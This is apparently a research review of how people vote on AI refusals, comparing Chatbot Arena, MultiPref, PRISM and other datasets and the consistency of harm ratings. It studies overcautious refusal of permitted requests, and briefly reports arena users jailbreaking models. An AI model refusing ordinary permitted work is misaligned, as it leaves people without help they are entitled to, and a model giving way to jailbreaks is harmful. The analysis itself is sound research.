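Zhang and colleagues tested an automated judge on pairs of refusals to MultiPref's harm-related requests, using only pairs over which human raters had disagreed. When only one refusal criticised the user or the request, the judge preferred it 65% of the time. When only one clearly stated a complete inability to comply, the judge preferred it 22% of the time. The disagreement among human raters makes it risky to infer human preferences from the judge's choices. The judge may also have preferred critical refusals because they were longer.

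People seem to want different things from a refusal. In *Beyond Compliance* (2026), a study of how creative writers respond to refusals from AI, writers were more or less willing to accept a refusal depending on its tone and explanation, and they differed in the tone and explanation they wanted.

### What a vote against a curt refusal means

A rater comparing two responses may prefer an answer that neither gives. For example, she might think the ideal reply to the pet question would discuss firmness and routine without naming physical methods, but have to choose between a list of methods and "I can't answer that." If she picks the list, the data will record a preference for full compliance that she doesn't hold. Ghafouri and colleagues warn that forced answers can hide uncertainty in this way. They also argue that raters tend to judge a response with both strengths and weaknesses by whichever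 feature stands out. A rater can see immediately that a curt refusal is useless, but has to imagine the harm that a helpful answer might do.

This makes caution thresholds hard to measure. A rater who dislikes a curt refusal may tolerate more harm in the helpful answer before she votes against it, and so appear less cautious than if the refusal had been polite and informative. Results from Zheng and colleagues suggest the effect could be considerable, because giving reasons closed more than a fifth of the gap in satisfaction between a bare refusal and full compliance.

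### Adding a third response

Researchers could learn more by asking each rater to rank a full compliance, a partial compliance and a refusal. The table gives one set of rankings that would produce the invented pool's 62% to 38% vote for refusal.

| Ranking, best to worst | Share of raters | Vote if shown only full compliance and the refusal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full, partial, refusal | 15% | Full compliance |
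| Full, refusal, partial | 3% | Full compliance |
| Partial, full, refusal | 20% | Full compliance |
| Partial, refusal, full | 32% | Refusal |
| Refusal, partial, full | 27% | Refusal |
| Refusal, full, partial | 3% | Refusal |

More than half of the raters who voted for full compliance would have preferred the partial answer. The partial answer would beat full compliance by 79% to 21% and the refusal by 67% to 33%. A dataset that compared only full compliance and the refusal would record a win for the refusal, without showing that most raters preferred the partial answer to the refusal.

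Rankings alone would not show whether raters disliked a refusal's tone or its lack of information, because partial compliance is both friendlier and more informative than a curt refusal. Researchers could randomly assign half of the raters a curt refusal and the other half a courteous one that gives no extra information. If, for example, full compliance beat the curt refusal in 38% of votes and the courteous one in only 25%, the difference of 13 percentage points would be due to wording. A preference for full compliance over both the courteous refusal and the partial answer would be the clearest evidence that a rater thought the model should give specific help.

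The responses should be similar in length, and raters should be able to mark all three as unacceptable. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4o write all five kinds of response to each of their requests. A follow-up could use much the same method but would need requests with riskier answers than an explanation of how vaccines work.

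## Votes on refusals by users, paid raters and experts

On Chatbot Arena, a website for comparing language models (now called LMArena), people type a request, read responses from two unnamed models, and pick the better one or call a tie. These voters wrote the requests themselves, whereas MultiPref's paid raters judged other people's requests. Arena users vote overwhelmingly against refusals, while MultiPref's raters slightly favor them. The two groups also saw different requests and responses, so it is hard to tell whether the gap arises because people who want an answer are less cautious than people paid to judge answers.

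### How refusals fare on Chatbot Arena

*LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025) has the most detailed count of votes on refusals. Pasch started with 57,477 arena comparisons and kept the 49,938 that consisted of one request and two responses. Longer conversations were less useful because users might have spent the later turns trying to get a model to comply after it had refused.

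Pasch divided refusals into ethical ("should not") and technical ("cannot"), and did the same for hedges, which he calls disclaimers. He found about 6,700 comparisons by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "I cannot", then labelled both responses in 1,750 of them by hand. He counted a refusal that mentioned both ethics and inability as ethical, and a response that declined but offered something else as a refusal.

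He then trained a small language model, RoBERTa, to label the whole dataset. It matched the hand labels on 88% of the responses held back for testing. Those responses came from the phrase search, so the error rate could be different in the full dataset, where 87% of responses neither refuse nor hedge. The table shows the votes for each type of response. The two right-hand columns give the share of wins excluding ties, which can be calculated from the published rates, and the share of wins against normal responses including ties.

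| Type of response | Number | Won | Lost | Tied | Won, ties left out | Won against normal responses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Normal | 87,054 | 36% | 33% | 31% | 52% | – |
| Ethical hedge | 1,235 | 38% | 34% | 28% | 53% | 27% |
| Technical hedge | 5,730 | 30% | 39% | 31% | 43% | 25% |
| Ethical refusal | 2,655 | 8% | 51% | 41% | 14% | 4% |
| Technical refusal | 3,202 | 16% | 46% | 39% | 26% | 13% |

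Users tolerated technical refusals ("I can't") better than ethical ones ("I shouldn't"). After Pasch adjusted for the models, the length of the responses and how closely they matched the request, an ethical refusal lowered a response's chance of winning by about 37 percentage points and a technical one by about 21.

Ethical hedges won far more often than refusals did. Their overall win rate was 38%, which is inflated because some were compared with refusals, but they still won 27% of the time against normal responses. The hand-labelled set contained only about 100 ethical hedges, so the classifier had few examples to train on.

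### What the ties hide

Pasch calculates win rates as a share of all votes, including ties, and 41% of the votes on ethical refusals were ties. A win rate of 8% therefore means that the other response won about 51% of the votes. Many of the ties probably came from comparisons in which both models refused.

An invented set of 100 ethical refusals shows how pairing refusals with each other could produce the ties in Pasch's data. Fifty face normal responses, winning 2 votes, losing 45 and tying 3. The other fifty face each other in 25 comparisons. Users call 19 of these ties and pick a winner in 6, which adds 6 wins, 6 losses and 38 ties. The total of 8 wins, 51 losses and 41 ties matches Pasch's data, as does the 4% win rate against normal responses. The real mixture was surely messier, since some refusals faced hedges or technical refusals. Still, Pasch's regression that included the other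 response's type explained 42% of the variation in ties among ethical refusals, while a similar regression explained 1% across the whole dataset.

The 8% is therefore an average over two different situations. The 4% is the better figure for comply-versus-refuse pairs, although it still counts ties as non-wins for the refusal.

### Sensitive requests and longer refusals

Pasch ran the requests that had drawn ethical refusals through OpenAI's moderation tool, an automated filter for harmful text, to see whether users accepted refusals more readily when a request was plainly risky. The tool flagged 796 requests and passed 1,859, including light-hearted jokes and questions about cheating in video games.

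Refusals won 11% of votes on flagged requests and 7% on the others, or about 20% and 11% with ties left out. Refusals of requests flagged as illicit did better but still lost more often than they won, with 15% wins, 34% losses and 51% ties. The figures for separate categories need some caution because Pasch reports identical rates for sexual and violent requests, and again for illicit and violent illicit requests, although the categories in each pair contain different numbers of requests. The matching rates may be a coincidence or a copying error.

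The filter identifies borderline requests only roughly. A request can pass it and still worry a reasonable person, as the pet question might well do. A more cautious rater might therefore have defended some of the refusals that Pasch describes as potentially overcautious.

Longer ethical refusals also won more often, by about 9 percentage points for each standard deviation of length. But that standard deviation seems to be calculated over all responses, most of which are not refusals, so few refusals would differ in length by that much. Refusals that stayed closer to the topic of the request did slightly better, by 1.6 points per standard deviation. Experiments that vary a refusal's wording while holding the request fixed are better evidence, since models may write longer refusals to different kinds of requests.

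### Three datasets, three directions

MultiPref's raters voted differently. *Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) compared MultiPref with 10,000 English-language arena conversations from the summer of 2024 and with PRISM, a dataset of about 8,000 conversations focused on controversial and value-laden topics. Kirk and colleagues recruited PRISM's participants from many countries. These participants were paid, as MultiPref's raters were, but wrote their own requests, as arena users do.

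A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read each pair and marked which response showed more of a given trait, such as refusing to answer. It could also decide that the trait didn't distinguish the two. Findeis and colleagues then measured how well these marks agreed with the human votes, leaving out ties. They used a version of Cohen's kappa that fixes chance agreement at one half, so if people preferred the response with the trait in a share *a* of pairs:

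κ = 2a − 1

Kappa for refusing to answer was 0.18 in MultiPref, −0.75 in the arena and −0.33 in PRISM. The table shows these kappas, and those for three related traits, converted back into shares of votes.

| The response that … | MultiPref | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| refuses to answer | 59% | 13% | 34% |
| has a more avoidant tone | 49% | 17% | 41% |
| contains less harmful information | 67% | 34% | 69% |
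| includes more ethical considerations | 66% | 49% | 64% |

The arena figure for refusals is close to Pasch's figure from a different release of arena data, given that Findeis and colleagues pooled ethical and technical refusals. MultiPref's 59% is close to the invented pool's 62%.

PRISM's participants voted against refusals about two times in three, but they preferred less harmful information slightly more often than MultiPref's raters did, and they also liked responses that raised ethical considerations. Someone who asks a model about abortion or immigration may well want a careful answer that takes moral objections seriously, and be annoyed to get no answer. A vote against a refusal is therefore weak evidence that a person doesn't care about harm.

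Arena users were unusual on both counts. They preferred the response with more harmful information about two times in three, and they chose the more offensive response in 87% of decided votes. The 87% figure covers only 70 of the 10,000 comparisons, so it reflects a few users looking for crude jokes more than the arena as a whole.

All of these figures depend on Gemini labelling refusals correctly. Two of the researchers checked 101 arena comparisons by hand, and Gemini's labels for whether the trait applied matched theirs in about 97%. This is limited evidence that it labels refusals well, because refusal distinguishes the two responses in so few pairs that a labeller who never marked a refusal would probably have matched the researchers more than 90% of the time.

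### A rough count of refusals in MultiPref

Zhang and colleagues' analysis did not establish how many of MultiPref's pairs are comply-versus-refuse, but Gemini's marks give a rough count. Gemini marked refusal as a difference between the two responses in about 5% of pairs, or roughly 500 out of 10,000. Zhang and colleagues' coding gives an estimate of about 195 diverging pairs, which would be 39% of that total, the same divergence rate as for MultiPref as a whole.

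The estimate is uncertain because the coders found so few comply-versus-refuse pairs. If such pairs really made up 2% of diverging pairs, raters would have diverged on about 16% of them, and if they made up 11%, on about 86%. Gemini and the coders may also have classified refusals differently, especially for responses like the one that rejects physical discipline of pets.

The count is more useful as an upper limit. Even if raters diverged on all 500 pairs, those pairs would make up only 13% of the roughly 3,900 diverging pairs. The overlapping categories in Zhang and colleagues' taxonomy allowed a share of up to 25%, which now looks too high.

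### Experts and non-experts on the same pairs

Two experts and two non-experts judged every pair of responses in MultiPref, so researchers can check whether expertise changes votes on the same request and responses. Findeis and colleagues found that the two groups had similar preferences, but that those of non-experts were stronger. For example, non-experts had a stronger preference for longer responses.

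Experts and non-experts may disagree about refusals even though refusing to answer isn't among the five traits with the largest differences between the groups. Findeis and colleagues ranked the differences by strength, which is kappa multiplied by the share of pairs to which a trait applies. Refusing applies to only 5% of MultiPref pairs, so its strength must lie between −0.05 and 0.05. The fifth-largest difference in strength was 0.06. To match it, one group would have had to prefer refusals about 60 percentage points more often than the other. If experts preferred the refusal in 40% of those pairs and non-experts in 80%, refusing would still not make the list.

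The individual votes and Gemini's marks are both public, so somebody could calculate the missing figure fairly easily.

### A weak signal in Anthropic's data

Bai and colleagues' HH-RLHF dataset also records the choices of paid raters. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, trained reward models on its roughly 169,000 pairs of chosen and rejected responses. Their best model had an AUROC of 0.74 when given only the text. Of the four features they added, whether a response was a refusal made the smallest difference, raising the AUROC to 0.76. A toxicity score raised it to 0.80, and all four features together raised it to 0.84.

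The gain of 0.02 measures only what the refusal label adds to the response text, where the model could already detect phrases such as "I can't help with that." It therefore doesn't show that Anthropic's raters hardly cared whether a response refused. Without a margin of error, it is also hard to know whether the gain is more than noise.

Refusals could also strongly affect raters' choices in individual pairs but have little effect on average. HH-RLHF combines comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness. If raters rejected refusals of harmless requests and chose refusals of dangerous ones, the two effects would partly cancel. This is consistent with Oprea and Bâra's conclusion that single features have weak effects while combinations of features matter.

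In one example, a user asks for pranks to play on a "nerd" at school. The rejected response opens with doubt about being able to help "exactly", then suggests filling the victim's locker with dog poop. The chosen response suggests tricking a gullible person into handing over a wallet or phone. A label based on phrases might count the rejected response as a refusal, although both responses help.

### Who comes to the arena, and what they ask

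Arena users are an unusual sample. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, compared arena conversations with WildChat, a collection of conversations from people who got free access to GPT models in exchange for sharing their logs. They describe the arena conversations as shorter, with more edge cases and ill-defined tasks, because people go there to evaluate models. WildChat conversations are closer to everyday use.

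In both datasets, the requests that led users to praise a response were slightly more toxic than average. When Liu and colleagues read some of them, they found users praising models for not refusing inappropriate requests. In the arena conversations, many of the praised responses came from attempts to jailbreak a model, meaning to get it to break its own rules. A user with that aim will vote against a refusal, so the vote is weak evidence of what the same person would want from a model at work.

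Liu and colleagues also found that refusals were about as common before complaints as before praise, which is harder to reconcile with the arena votes. Refusals made up about 2.5% of responses in the arena conversations and less than 1% in WildChat. With 1,000 responses in each group, 2.5% is only 25 refusals, so a moderate difference could easily have gone undetected. The setting may also matter, because a person in an ordinary chat sees only the refusal and may accept it or leave without comment. An arena voter usually sees it beside an answer from a model that complied, which can make the refusal look unnecessary.

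People may also change what they ask when they expect a refusal. Kireyev and Vitorino (2025), in *User preferences for large language model refusals*, allowed for this in a discrete choice model of LMArena votes. Such models assume that a person gives each option a value and picks the one with the highest value, and economists estimate these values from people's choices. In this model, users choose whether to make a safe or a risky request and which language model gives the best response, given that some may refuse.

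Kireyev and Vitorino found that proprietary models gave better responses and had larger market shares than open-source ones, but also refused more. These refusals let weaker open-source models compete for risky requests. If a rule made all models refuse alike, proprietary models could gain an even larger share.

Arena votes are weak evidence about market shares because Arena users don't know which models they are comparing, while customers choose a model by name and also consider price, habit and what their employer allows. But if users do take risky requests to models that will answer them, the requests in any dataset already reflect people's expectations about refusals. A service known for refusing may receive few borderline requests, and the people who still send them may be unusually patient or determined.

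### Why arena users and paid raters disagree

The simplest explanation is that arena users wrote the requests and want them answered. PRISM partly tests this, because its participants were paid and also wrote their own requests. They should have voted like arena users if only authorship mattered, and like MultiPref's raters if only payment mattered. Their 34% falls between the arena's 13% and MultiPref's 59%, so both could matter, but PRISM's topics might also differ enough to explain the whole pattern.

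A second explanation is that paid raters follow instructions. MultiPref's raters had to choose the more harmless response as well as the one they preferred overall, and the first question may have made them think about harm when they answered the second. Arena users just vote for the response they like better. Both explanations predict that paid raters will look more cautious than users, so the published votes can't distinguish between the two explanations.

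The requests also differ, partly because MultiPref draws on Anthropic's harmlessness data. Pasch's figures suggest that this doesn't fully explain the gap. Even for arena requests that the filter flagged as illicit, refusals won only about 31% of decided votes, compared with 59% in MultiPref. Some of those wins were probably against other refusals, so the figure against helpful responses would be even lower. But the filter may flag both a joke about shoplifting and a serious request for a weapon as illicit, and MultiPref may contain more of the serious requests.

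The responses also came from different models, and voters may prefer a good model's polite refusal to a weak model's clumsy answer, whatever they think about the risk. A preference for longer responses doesn't seem to explain the gap. MultiPref's raters preferred the longer response in about 68% of decided votes and arena users in 58%, so if refusals were the shorter responses, MultiPref's raters should have been harsher on them than arena users were.

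Most of the comparisons behind these explanations change several things at once, as the next table shows.

| Comparison | Same requests? | Same responses? | Refusal result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ethical and technical refusals in the arena | No | No | Ethical refusals lose more often |
| Flagged and unflagged arena requests | No | No | Refusals do slightly better on flagged requests |
| MultiPref, arena and PRISM | No | No | 59%, 13% and 34% for the refusal |
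| Experts and non-experts in MultiPref | Yes | Yes | Not published |

Both responses in an arena pair answer the same request, so a vote is a fair test of which one that user preferred. Votes from different groups of people are harder to compare because the groups judged different responses. Even MultiPref, which reuses some arena requests, has newly generated responses to them.

A cleaner experiment would show paid raters a sample of the comply-versus-refuse pairs that arena users have already judged. Half of the raters could follow guidelines that mention harm, and half could pick the response they like better. If the second group voted for refusals much more often than the arena users had, the likely reason would be that arena users wrote the requests themselves or differ from paid raters in other ways. A difference between the two groups of raters would show the effect of the guidelines.

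### Averages and individual pairs

Each arena comparison has one vote, so the arena can't show a split, but the average limits how common splits could be. A panel of four can split only if at least one member votes for the refusal. If every refusal had a 4% chance of winning each vote against a normal response, the chance of this would be 1 − 0.96⁴, or 15%. Splits would be rarer if support were concentrated in particular pairs, and there would be none if everyone agreed that the refusal was better in one pair out of 25 and worse in the rest.

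So panels of four arena users would split on at most about 15% of such pairs, if the other three voted as people do on their own requests. But panelists normally haven't written the request they judge. They might have more sympathy for the refusal, and the split rate could then be much higher.

MultiPref's average vote puts almost no limit on how often raters split over a pair. If every comply-versus-refuse pair divided raters 59 to 41 and nobody called a tie, panels of four would split on about 85% of pairs. If raters unanimously preferred the refusal in 59% of pairs and the other response in the rest, they would never split. The rough estimate of 39% for diverging preferences falls between these rates, and the rate for all splits is probably higher. But if the estimate is roughly right, MultiPref's raters agreed on many of these pairs, favouring refusal in some and compliance in others.

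## Stable caution or unstable judgment in the individual rater

Raters could split two to two over the pet question because some are consistently more cautious than others, or because they would vote differently a week later. To find out which, researchers have to follow individual raters across many requests and preferably ask them about some requests twice. Few have done so, and most of the evidence consists of ratings of how harmful a request is, which only indirectly show how raters would choose between a helpful response and a refusal.

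### The parts of a judgment

Statisticians often treat one rater's judgment of one item as a sum of five parts:

judgment = average + rater effect + item effect + rater-by-item effect + error

The average covers all raters and all items. The rater effect is how much stricter or more lenient a person is than the average rater, and the item effect is how much worse an item seems to raters in general. The rater-by-item effect is a person's particular reaction to a particular item. For example, a dog trainer may be relaxed about most requests but strict about the pet question. Error is whatever would change if the same person judged the same item again, because of mood, a misclick or whichever consideration came to mind first.

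Stable caution can show up in the rater effect or the rater-by-item effect, while unstable judgment shows up as error. In an invented example, two raters use a scale from 0 to 100 to score the harm of answering each of two requests.

| | Pet question | Question about picking a lock | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rater A | 70 | 40 | 55 |
| Rater B | 30 | 40 | 35 |
| Average | 50 | 40 | 45 |

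The overall average is 45. Rater A's average is 10 points above that, and the pet question's is 5 points above it. Adding these gives 60, but she gave the pet question 70. The other 10 points could mean that she cares especially about animals, or that she would have said 60 on another day. More raters or more requests wouldn't settle this, because each new rating would also combine the rater's particular view of that request with day-to-day variation.

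If she gives 70 again when asked a second time, she probably does care about animals. Across many raters and items, half the average squared difference between first and second ratings estimates the error variance, and the rest of the unexplained variance comes from the rater-by-item effect. Without repeat ratings, researchers can't separate the two. *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?* (2026), for instance, uses a model with separate effects for raters and dialogues and a single residual term for everything else.

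Repeated ratings cost little to collect when the judges are language models. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026), differences between automated judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance in ratings on a safety benchmark, and how individual judges reacted to particular items accounted for another 16.7%. The breakdown could be very different for people, and no comparable one exists for human votes on refusals.

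### Two pools with the same votes

The overall vote share also can't distinguish a divided pool of raters from an undecided one. Suppose 60% of raters in the divided pool choose the refusal with probability 0.9 and the other 40% choose it with probability 0.2, while everyone in the undecided pool chooses it with probability 0.62. Refusal gets 62% of the votes on average in both pools, since 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62.

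Two raters drawn at random also agree 53% of the time in both pools. The pools differ only when the same rater judges two equivalent pairs. In the divided pool, a rater who usually prefers refusal gives the same judgment both times with probability 0.9² + 0.1², or 82%, and one who usually prefers the helpful response does so with probability 0.2² + 0.8², or 68%. The average, weighted by group size, is 76%.

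| | Divided pool | Undecided pool |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Votes for the refusal | 62% | 62% |
| Panels of four that split | 83% | 83% |
| Two different raters agree | 53% | 53% |
| One rater agrees with herself on an equivalent pair | 76% | 53% |

The gap between the last two rows, agreement with oneself and agreement with others, is always twice the variance in raters' probabilities of choosing the refusal. In the undecided pool, everyone has the same probability, so there is no gap. If 62% of raters always chose the refusal and the rest never did, every rater would always agree with herself. The divided pool is about halfway between these extremes, so even a pool that is really divided over caution can contain many raters who sometimes change their votes.

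A developer couldn't tell the pools apart from a single pair, however many raters judged it. Giving each rater many similar pairs would help, because raters in the divided pool would choose the refusal either about 90% or about 20% of the time. But real requests differ from one another. A rater who chooses refusals for questions about weapons and answers for questions about drugs may have a settled view on each subject, or may be voting almost at random.

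Repeats don't have to cost much. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 others in between so she is less likely to remember her first answer. In their example, 500 repeats at $0.50 each add $250 to a budget of $5,000. If the repeats were independent, the margin of error on the agreement rate would be about 4 percentage points, small enough to easily distinguish 76% from 53%.

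### One hundred raters and 150 prompts

In *PLURIHARMS*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) collected the kind of data needed to measure a rater effect by asking 100 people in the United States to rate the same 150 prompts. Participants imagined that an AI assistant gave a helpful and accurate response to each prompt, then rated how harmful that would be from 0 to 100. A question about the weather in Seattle marked the bottom of the scale and a request for help with child trafficking marked the top.

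The researchers had a language model write 11 versions of each of 5,692 starting prompts, ranging from harmless to plainly harmful. They then used an algorithm to select 150 that covered a variety of subjects and were mostly of intermediate harm. Raters disagreed most about prompts of middling to fairly high harm, including one about objects that the academic literature records in cases of self-harm.

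The next table shows how much of the variance in ratings different sets of predictors explained.

| Predictors | Variance explained |
| --- | --- |
| Features of the prompt | 27.3% |
| Traits of the rater | 2.3% |
| Traits of the rater and their interactions | 6.9% |

Features such as child harm, self-harm and criminal activity raised ratings, while psychological and social harm were associated with lower ones. Raters gave higher ratings if they had experienced more toxicity online or used social media more often. Men, more educated raters and more liberal raters gave lower ones. Some traits interacted; for example, ratings differed more by political views among people with more experience of online toxicity.

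These trait effects are less certain than they look. The statistical model behind them included an effect for each prompt but none for each rater, so it treated one person's 150 ratings as 150 independent pieces of evidence about the effect of a trait such as education. With only 100 raters, ten traits unrelated to harm would still explain about 10% of the differences between raters' averages by chance.

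Traits also did little to predict which prompts a person would find especially harmful. A model with prompt features, traits and their combinations explained about 30% of the variance, only slightly more than prompt features alone.

### How large the rater effect is

Small trait effects don't rule out large, stable differences between raters. Two women of the same age, education and politics can have quite different attitudes to risk. The traits and their interactions can't explain more variance than exists between raters' averages, so the 6.9% they explain is a minimum for the rater effect in this sample, even if some of the associations are due to chance.

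Li and colleagues don't report the rater effect, but figures from Ghafouri and colleagues, who reanalysed the same ratings, allow a rough estimate. They split the raters in half by a measure of inconsistency and found that the average ratings of the two halves differed by 13.19 points, with a t-statistic of 5.31. A t-statistic is a difference divided by its standard error, so the standard error was about 2.5 points. With about 50 raters in each half, that implies that individual raters' averages had a standard deviation of about 12.4 points within each half. Including the gap between the halves raises it to about 14 points across all raters.

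A difference of 14 points is substantial. If raters' averages follow a bell curve, about a sixth of raters average at least 14 points above the norm for the same 150 prompts, and another sixth average at least 14 points below it. Errors on single prompts mostly cancel out over that many ratings, so they can explain little of this spread.

The rater effect's share of the variance depends on how widely the individual ratings vary, which neither paper reports. If their standard deviation is 35 points, the rater effect makes up about 16% of the variance. Even at 50 points, the highest possible on this scale, it makes up about 8%. The prompt matters more than the rater, but the rater effect's share is still several times the 2.3% for traits.

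But a high average could reflect a habit of using the upper part of the scale rather than caution. *VetScore* (2026), a paper on checking AI answers to veterinary questions, addresses this problem by estimating each rater's sensitivity to harm, along with the points at which the rater moved from one score to the next. It used this analysis because raters agreed only moderately on how harmful individual claims could be (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.451). The reliability of the differences between raters was 0.99, so another set of ratings would probably put the same people at the strict end.

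*VetScore* adjusts for these differences so that they don't distort a claim's harm score. That makes sense if strict raters just use higher numbers, but it would be a mistake if they worry more about animals. Asking raters to choose between two responses avoids this problem, because a rater who tends to give high numbers has no reason to prefer refusals.

### What one rating tells about the next

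If raters have stable views, their ratings of some prompts should help predict their ratings of others. Li and colleagues tested this by giving language models the ratings of 100 prompts and having them predict ratings of the remaining 50. When GPT-4.1 was given the average ratings of all participants, its predictions were off by a mean of 25.4 points, hardly better than the 26.3 points with no examples. When it was given a person's own ratings, the error fell to 19.6 points.

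Some of the improvement probably comes from learning whether a person gives high or low ratings overall. The comparison doesn't include a method that adjusts only for this, so it can't show how much more the model learned. Habits such as using only round numbers or extreme scores could also help the model's predictions. When GPT-4.1 first summarised a person's values in words and used the summary instead of the ratings, the error was 23.3 points, possibly because the summary left out such habits.

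There is also some evidence that individual raters react consistently to particular subjects. When the model was given only 10 or 20 of a person's ratings, it predicted her rating of a new prompt better if those ratings were for the most similar prompts. Choosing similar prompts made no consistent difference when the model was given average ratings, so the advantage probably didn't come only from similar prompts being similarly harmful. A person's rating of one question about self-harm seems to help predict her ratings of other such questions, beyond what her general strictness would predict.

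These results show stability only over about an hour. Participants rated each prompt once, in a session that lasted a median of 65 minutes and included questionnaires. Someone who was anxious or irritable could have given consistently high ratings that day and lower ones a week later.

### Identical responses and reworded prompts

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for raters who contradicted themselves. In PRISM, they found 44 cases in which a person gave scores at least 15 points apart to the same response from the same model to the same prompt. The average gap was 35 points. One participant scored "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

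They classified 25 of the 44 cases as scores with no real preference behind them, mostly for greetings and simple facts. They attributed another 14 to preferences that people formed on the spot. Two of these are more relevant to refusal. A noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model got 87 and 54 from the same person, and a reply that agreed to change the subject from slavery got 90 and 59. Even the lower scores are above the middle of the scale, so it isn't clear that either person would have changed her vote in a comparison.

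PRISM doesn't show how common such changes are, because the researchers don't report how many identical responses received similar scores. For a broader set of similar items, they give conflicting rates of 19.9% in one table and 54.9% in another, at the same level of similarity. That set also includes different responses to the same prompt, which people ought to score differently.

PluriHarms has no identical repeats, so the researchers looked for prompts that made the same request in different words. They found three such pairs and compared each person's two ratings.

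| Subject of the two prompts | Average ratings | Ratings more than 30 points apart |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24.2% |

Across the three pairs, 16.7% of ratings were more than 30 points apart. The Goldman Sachs questions are harmless and easy to judge, so the other two pairs are probably more representative of borderline requests.

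The reactor prompts are not a very clean test. Raters as a group found one wording about 15 points more harmful, so part of the difference is an item effect shared by many raters. One prompt mentions ignoring alarms, and the other mentions suppressing automatic shutdown mechanisms. A person who knows little about reactors might see the danger only in the first. Her caution threshold could stay the same while the harm she perceives changes.

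The app prompts are more informative because their average scores were almost equal, yet 22% of raters scored them more than 30 points apart. But one prompt asks how a security researcher would find weaknesses "without exploiting them", while the other asks for detailed steps, so a careful rater could reasonably object to only one. The 22% therefore includes both unstable judgments and stable reactions to small differences in wording, which the variance model also can't separate unless raters score identical prompts more than once.

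### The 35.7% headline rate

Ghafouri and colleagues also report a higher rate for similar PluriHarms prompts, with 35.7% of ratings at least 15 points apart. But only 281 of the 673 comparisons behind this figure involve equivalent prompts. The other 392 come from four pairs in which the researchers expected raters to find one prompt more harmful. In one pair, both prompts describe children tormenting a cat, but the second asks for injuries and abuse over several days.

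A sensible rater could easily score those prompts 20 points apart, and that gap would be included in the 35.7% as an inconsistency. In the paper's breakdown, raters scored the more harmful prompt over 15 points higher in 27% of these comparisons (106 cases). Those cases make up 44% of the 240 supposed inconsistencies.

For the equivalent prompts alone, 29.2% of ratings were more than 15 points apart. On a stricter test for the other four pairs, raters got the order wrong by more than 15 points in 7.9% of comparisons. One person gave the milder prompt about the cat 100 and the more graphic one 6, which looks like a mistake or a misunderstanding of the scale. These rates are unlikely to be very accurate for other requests, because there were only seven pairs and one researcher decided which were equivalent.

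### Are permissive raters less consistent?

Inconsistency would matter more if it pushed harm ratings in one direction. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that it lowers them, because raters with higher inconsistency scores gave lower harm ratings on average, with a correlation of −0.65. If they are right, a developer who counts everyone's votes equally could end up with a more permissive model partly because some raters' judgments are unstable.

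Their measure doesn't use repeated ratings. They grouped prompts into themes such as self-harm and privacy, and calculated how much each person's ratings varied within a theme. They then divided this by the variance they would expect if they picked the same number of prompts at random from everything the person had rated:

inconsistency ratio = variance within the theme / expected variance for random prompts

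The prompts in PluriHarms deliberately range in severity, so a rater who carefully distinguishes mild from severe requests about self-harm can get a higher ratio than one who rates them all alike, even though a ratio well below 1 is meant to indicate a settled view.

The upper limit of the scale can also make a strict rater seem more consistent than a lenient one. Suppose five prompts about self-harm have harm levels of 40, 50, 60, 70 and 80, and five milder prompts about other subjects have levels from 0 to 40. A strict rater always adds 40 points and a lenient one always subtracts 20, but neither can go below 0 or above 100. The strict rater scores the self-harm prompts 80, 90, 100, 100 and 100, and the lenient rater scores them 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60. Both would give exactly the same scores if they rated the prompts again, yet the strict rater's inconsistency ratio is 0.17 and the lenient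 rater's is 0.53.

Dividing by each person's usual variance doesn't remove the effect, because the strict rater still spreads out her scores for milder prompts. On those prompts, the lenient rater runs into the bottom of the scale and gets the lower ratio. But the measure only covers prompts with a harm theme, so the top of the scale probably matters more. It is unknown how much of the −0.65 this explains. Permissive raters might also really be less consistent, perhaps because some of them have thought less about the risks. It would support this explanation if they also gave more divergent ratings to the app prompts, where the averages are close to the middle of the scale.

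The ratio is also not much of a guide to which people are unreliable. In a model of the ratio, differences between raters accounted for about 11% of the unexplained variance and differences between themes for about 51%. A person can have a low ratio on child harm and a high one on economic harm, so removing her from the dataset would also discard her steadier ratings.

### Majority classifications that flip

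Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew five raters and classified a prompt as harmful if most of them rated it above 50. Drawing only from the more consistent half of raters changed the classification of 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%), and drawing only from the less consistent half changed 11. The paper reports that filtering out inconsistent raters changes the classification of 18.6% of prompts, but that figure seems to be the sum of both results (28 of 150), and only the 17 changes came from filtering out inconsistent raters.

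Even the 11.3% doesn't show that unstable judgments distort the majority. The more consistent half gave higher ratings, so keeping only those raters would probably make more prompts count as harmful even if their judgments were no more stable. Removing any half of the raters could also flip the majority on some closely divided prompts. A fairer comparison would remove random halves, or halves with the same average rating.

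The result shows that the choice of raters matters for borderline requests. How that choice affects a trained model depends on how the developer combines the raters' votes.

### From harm ratings to votes

PluriHarms measures how much harm raters perceive, but their votes on whether a model should answer would also depend on their caution thresholds. One rater may score a request at 70 and still want an answer because she thinks adults should decide for themselves, while another may score it at 30 and prefer a refusal because she sees little benefit in answering. The 14-point differences between raters could therefore lead to large differences in votes, or differences in their thresholds could partly cancel them out.

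A rater's harm ratings and her votes on refusals can also differ in stability. If the harm she perceives in a request varies between 60 and 90, her ratings are unstable, but with a threshold of 40 she will vote for the refusal every time. With a threshold of 75, the same variation will often change her vote. Votes should be least stable when perceived harm is close to the threshold, which is likely to happen often with borderline requests. The wording of the refusal could also affect votes, and PluriHarms participants did not read refusals.

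### Repeated votes on ordinary pairs

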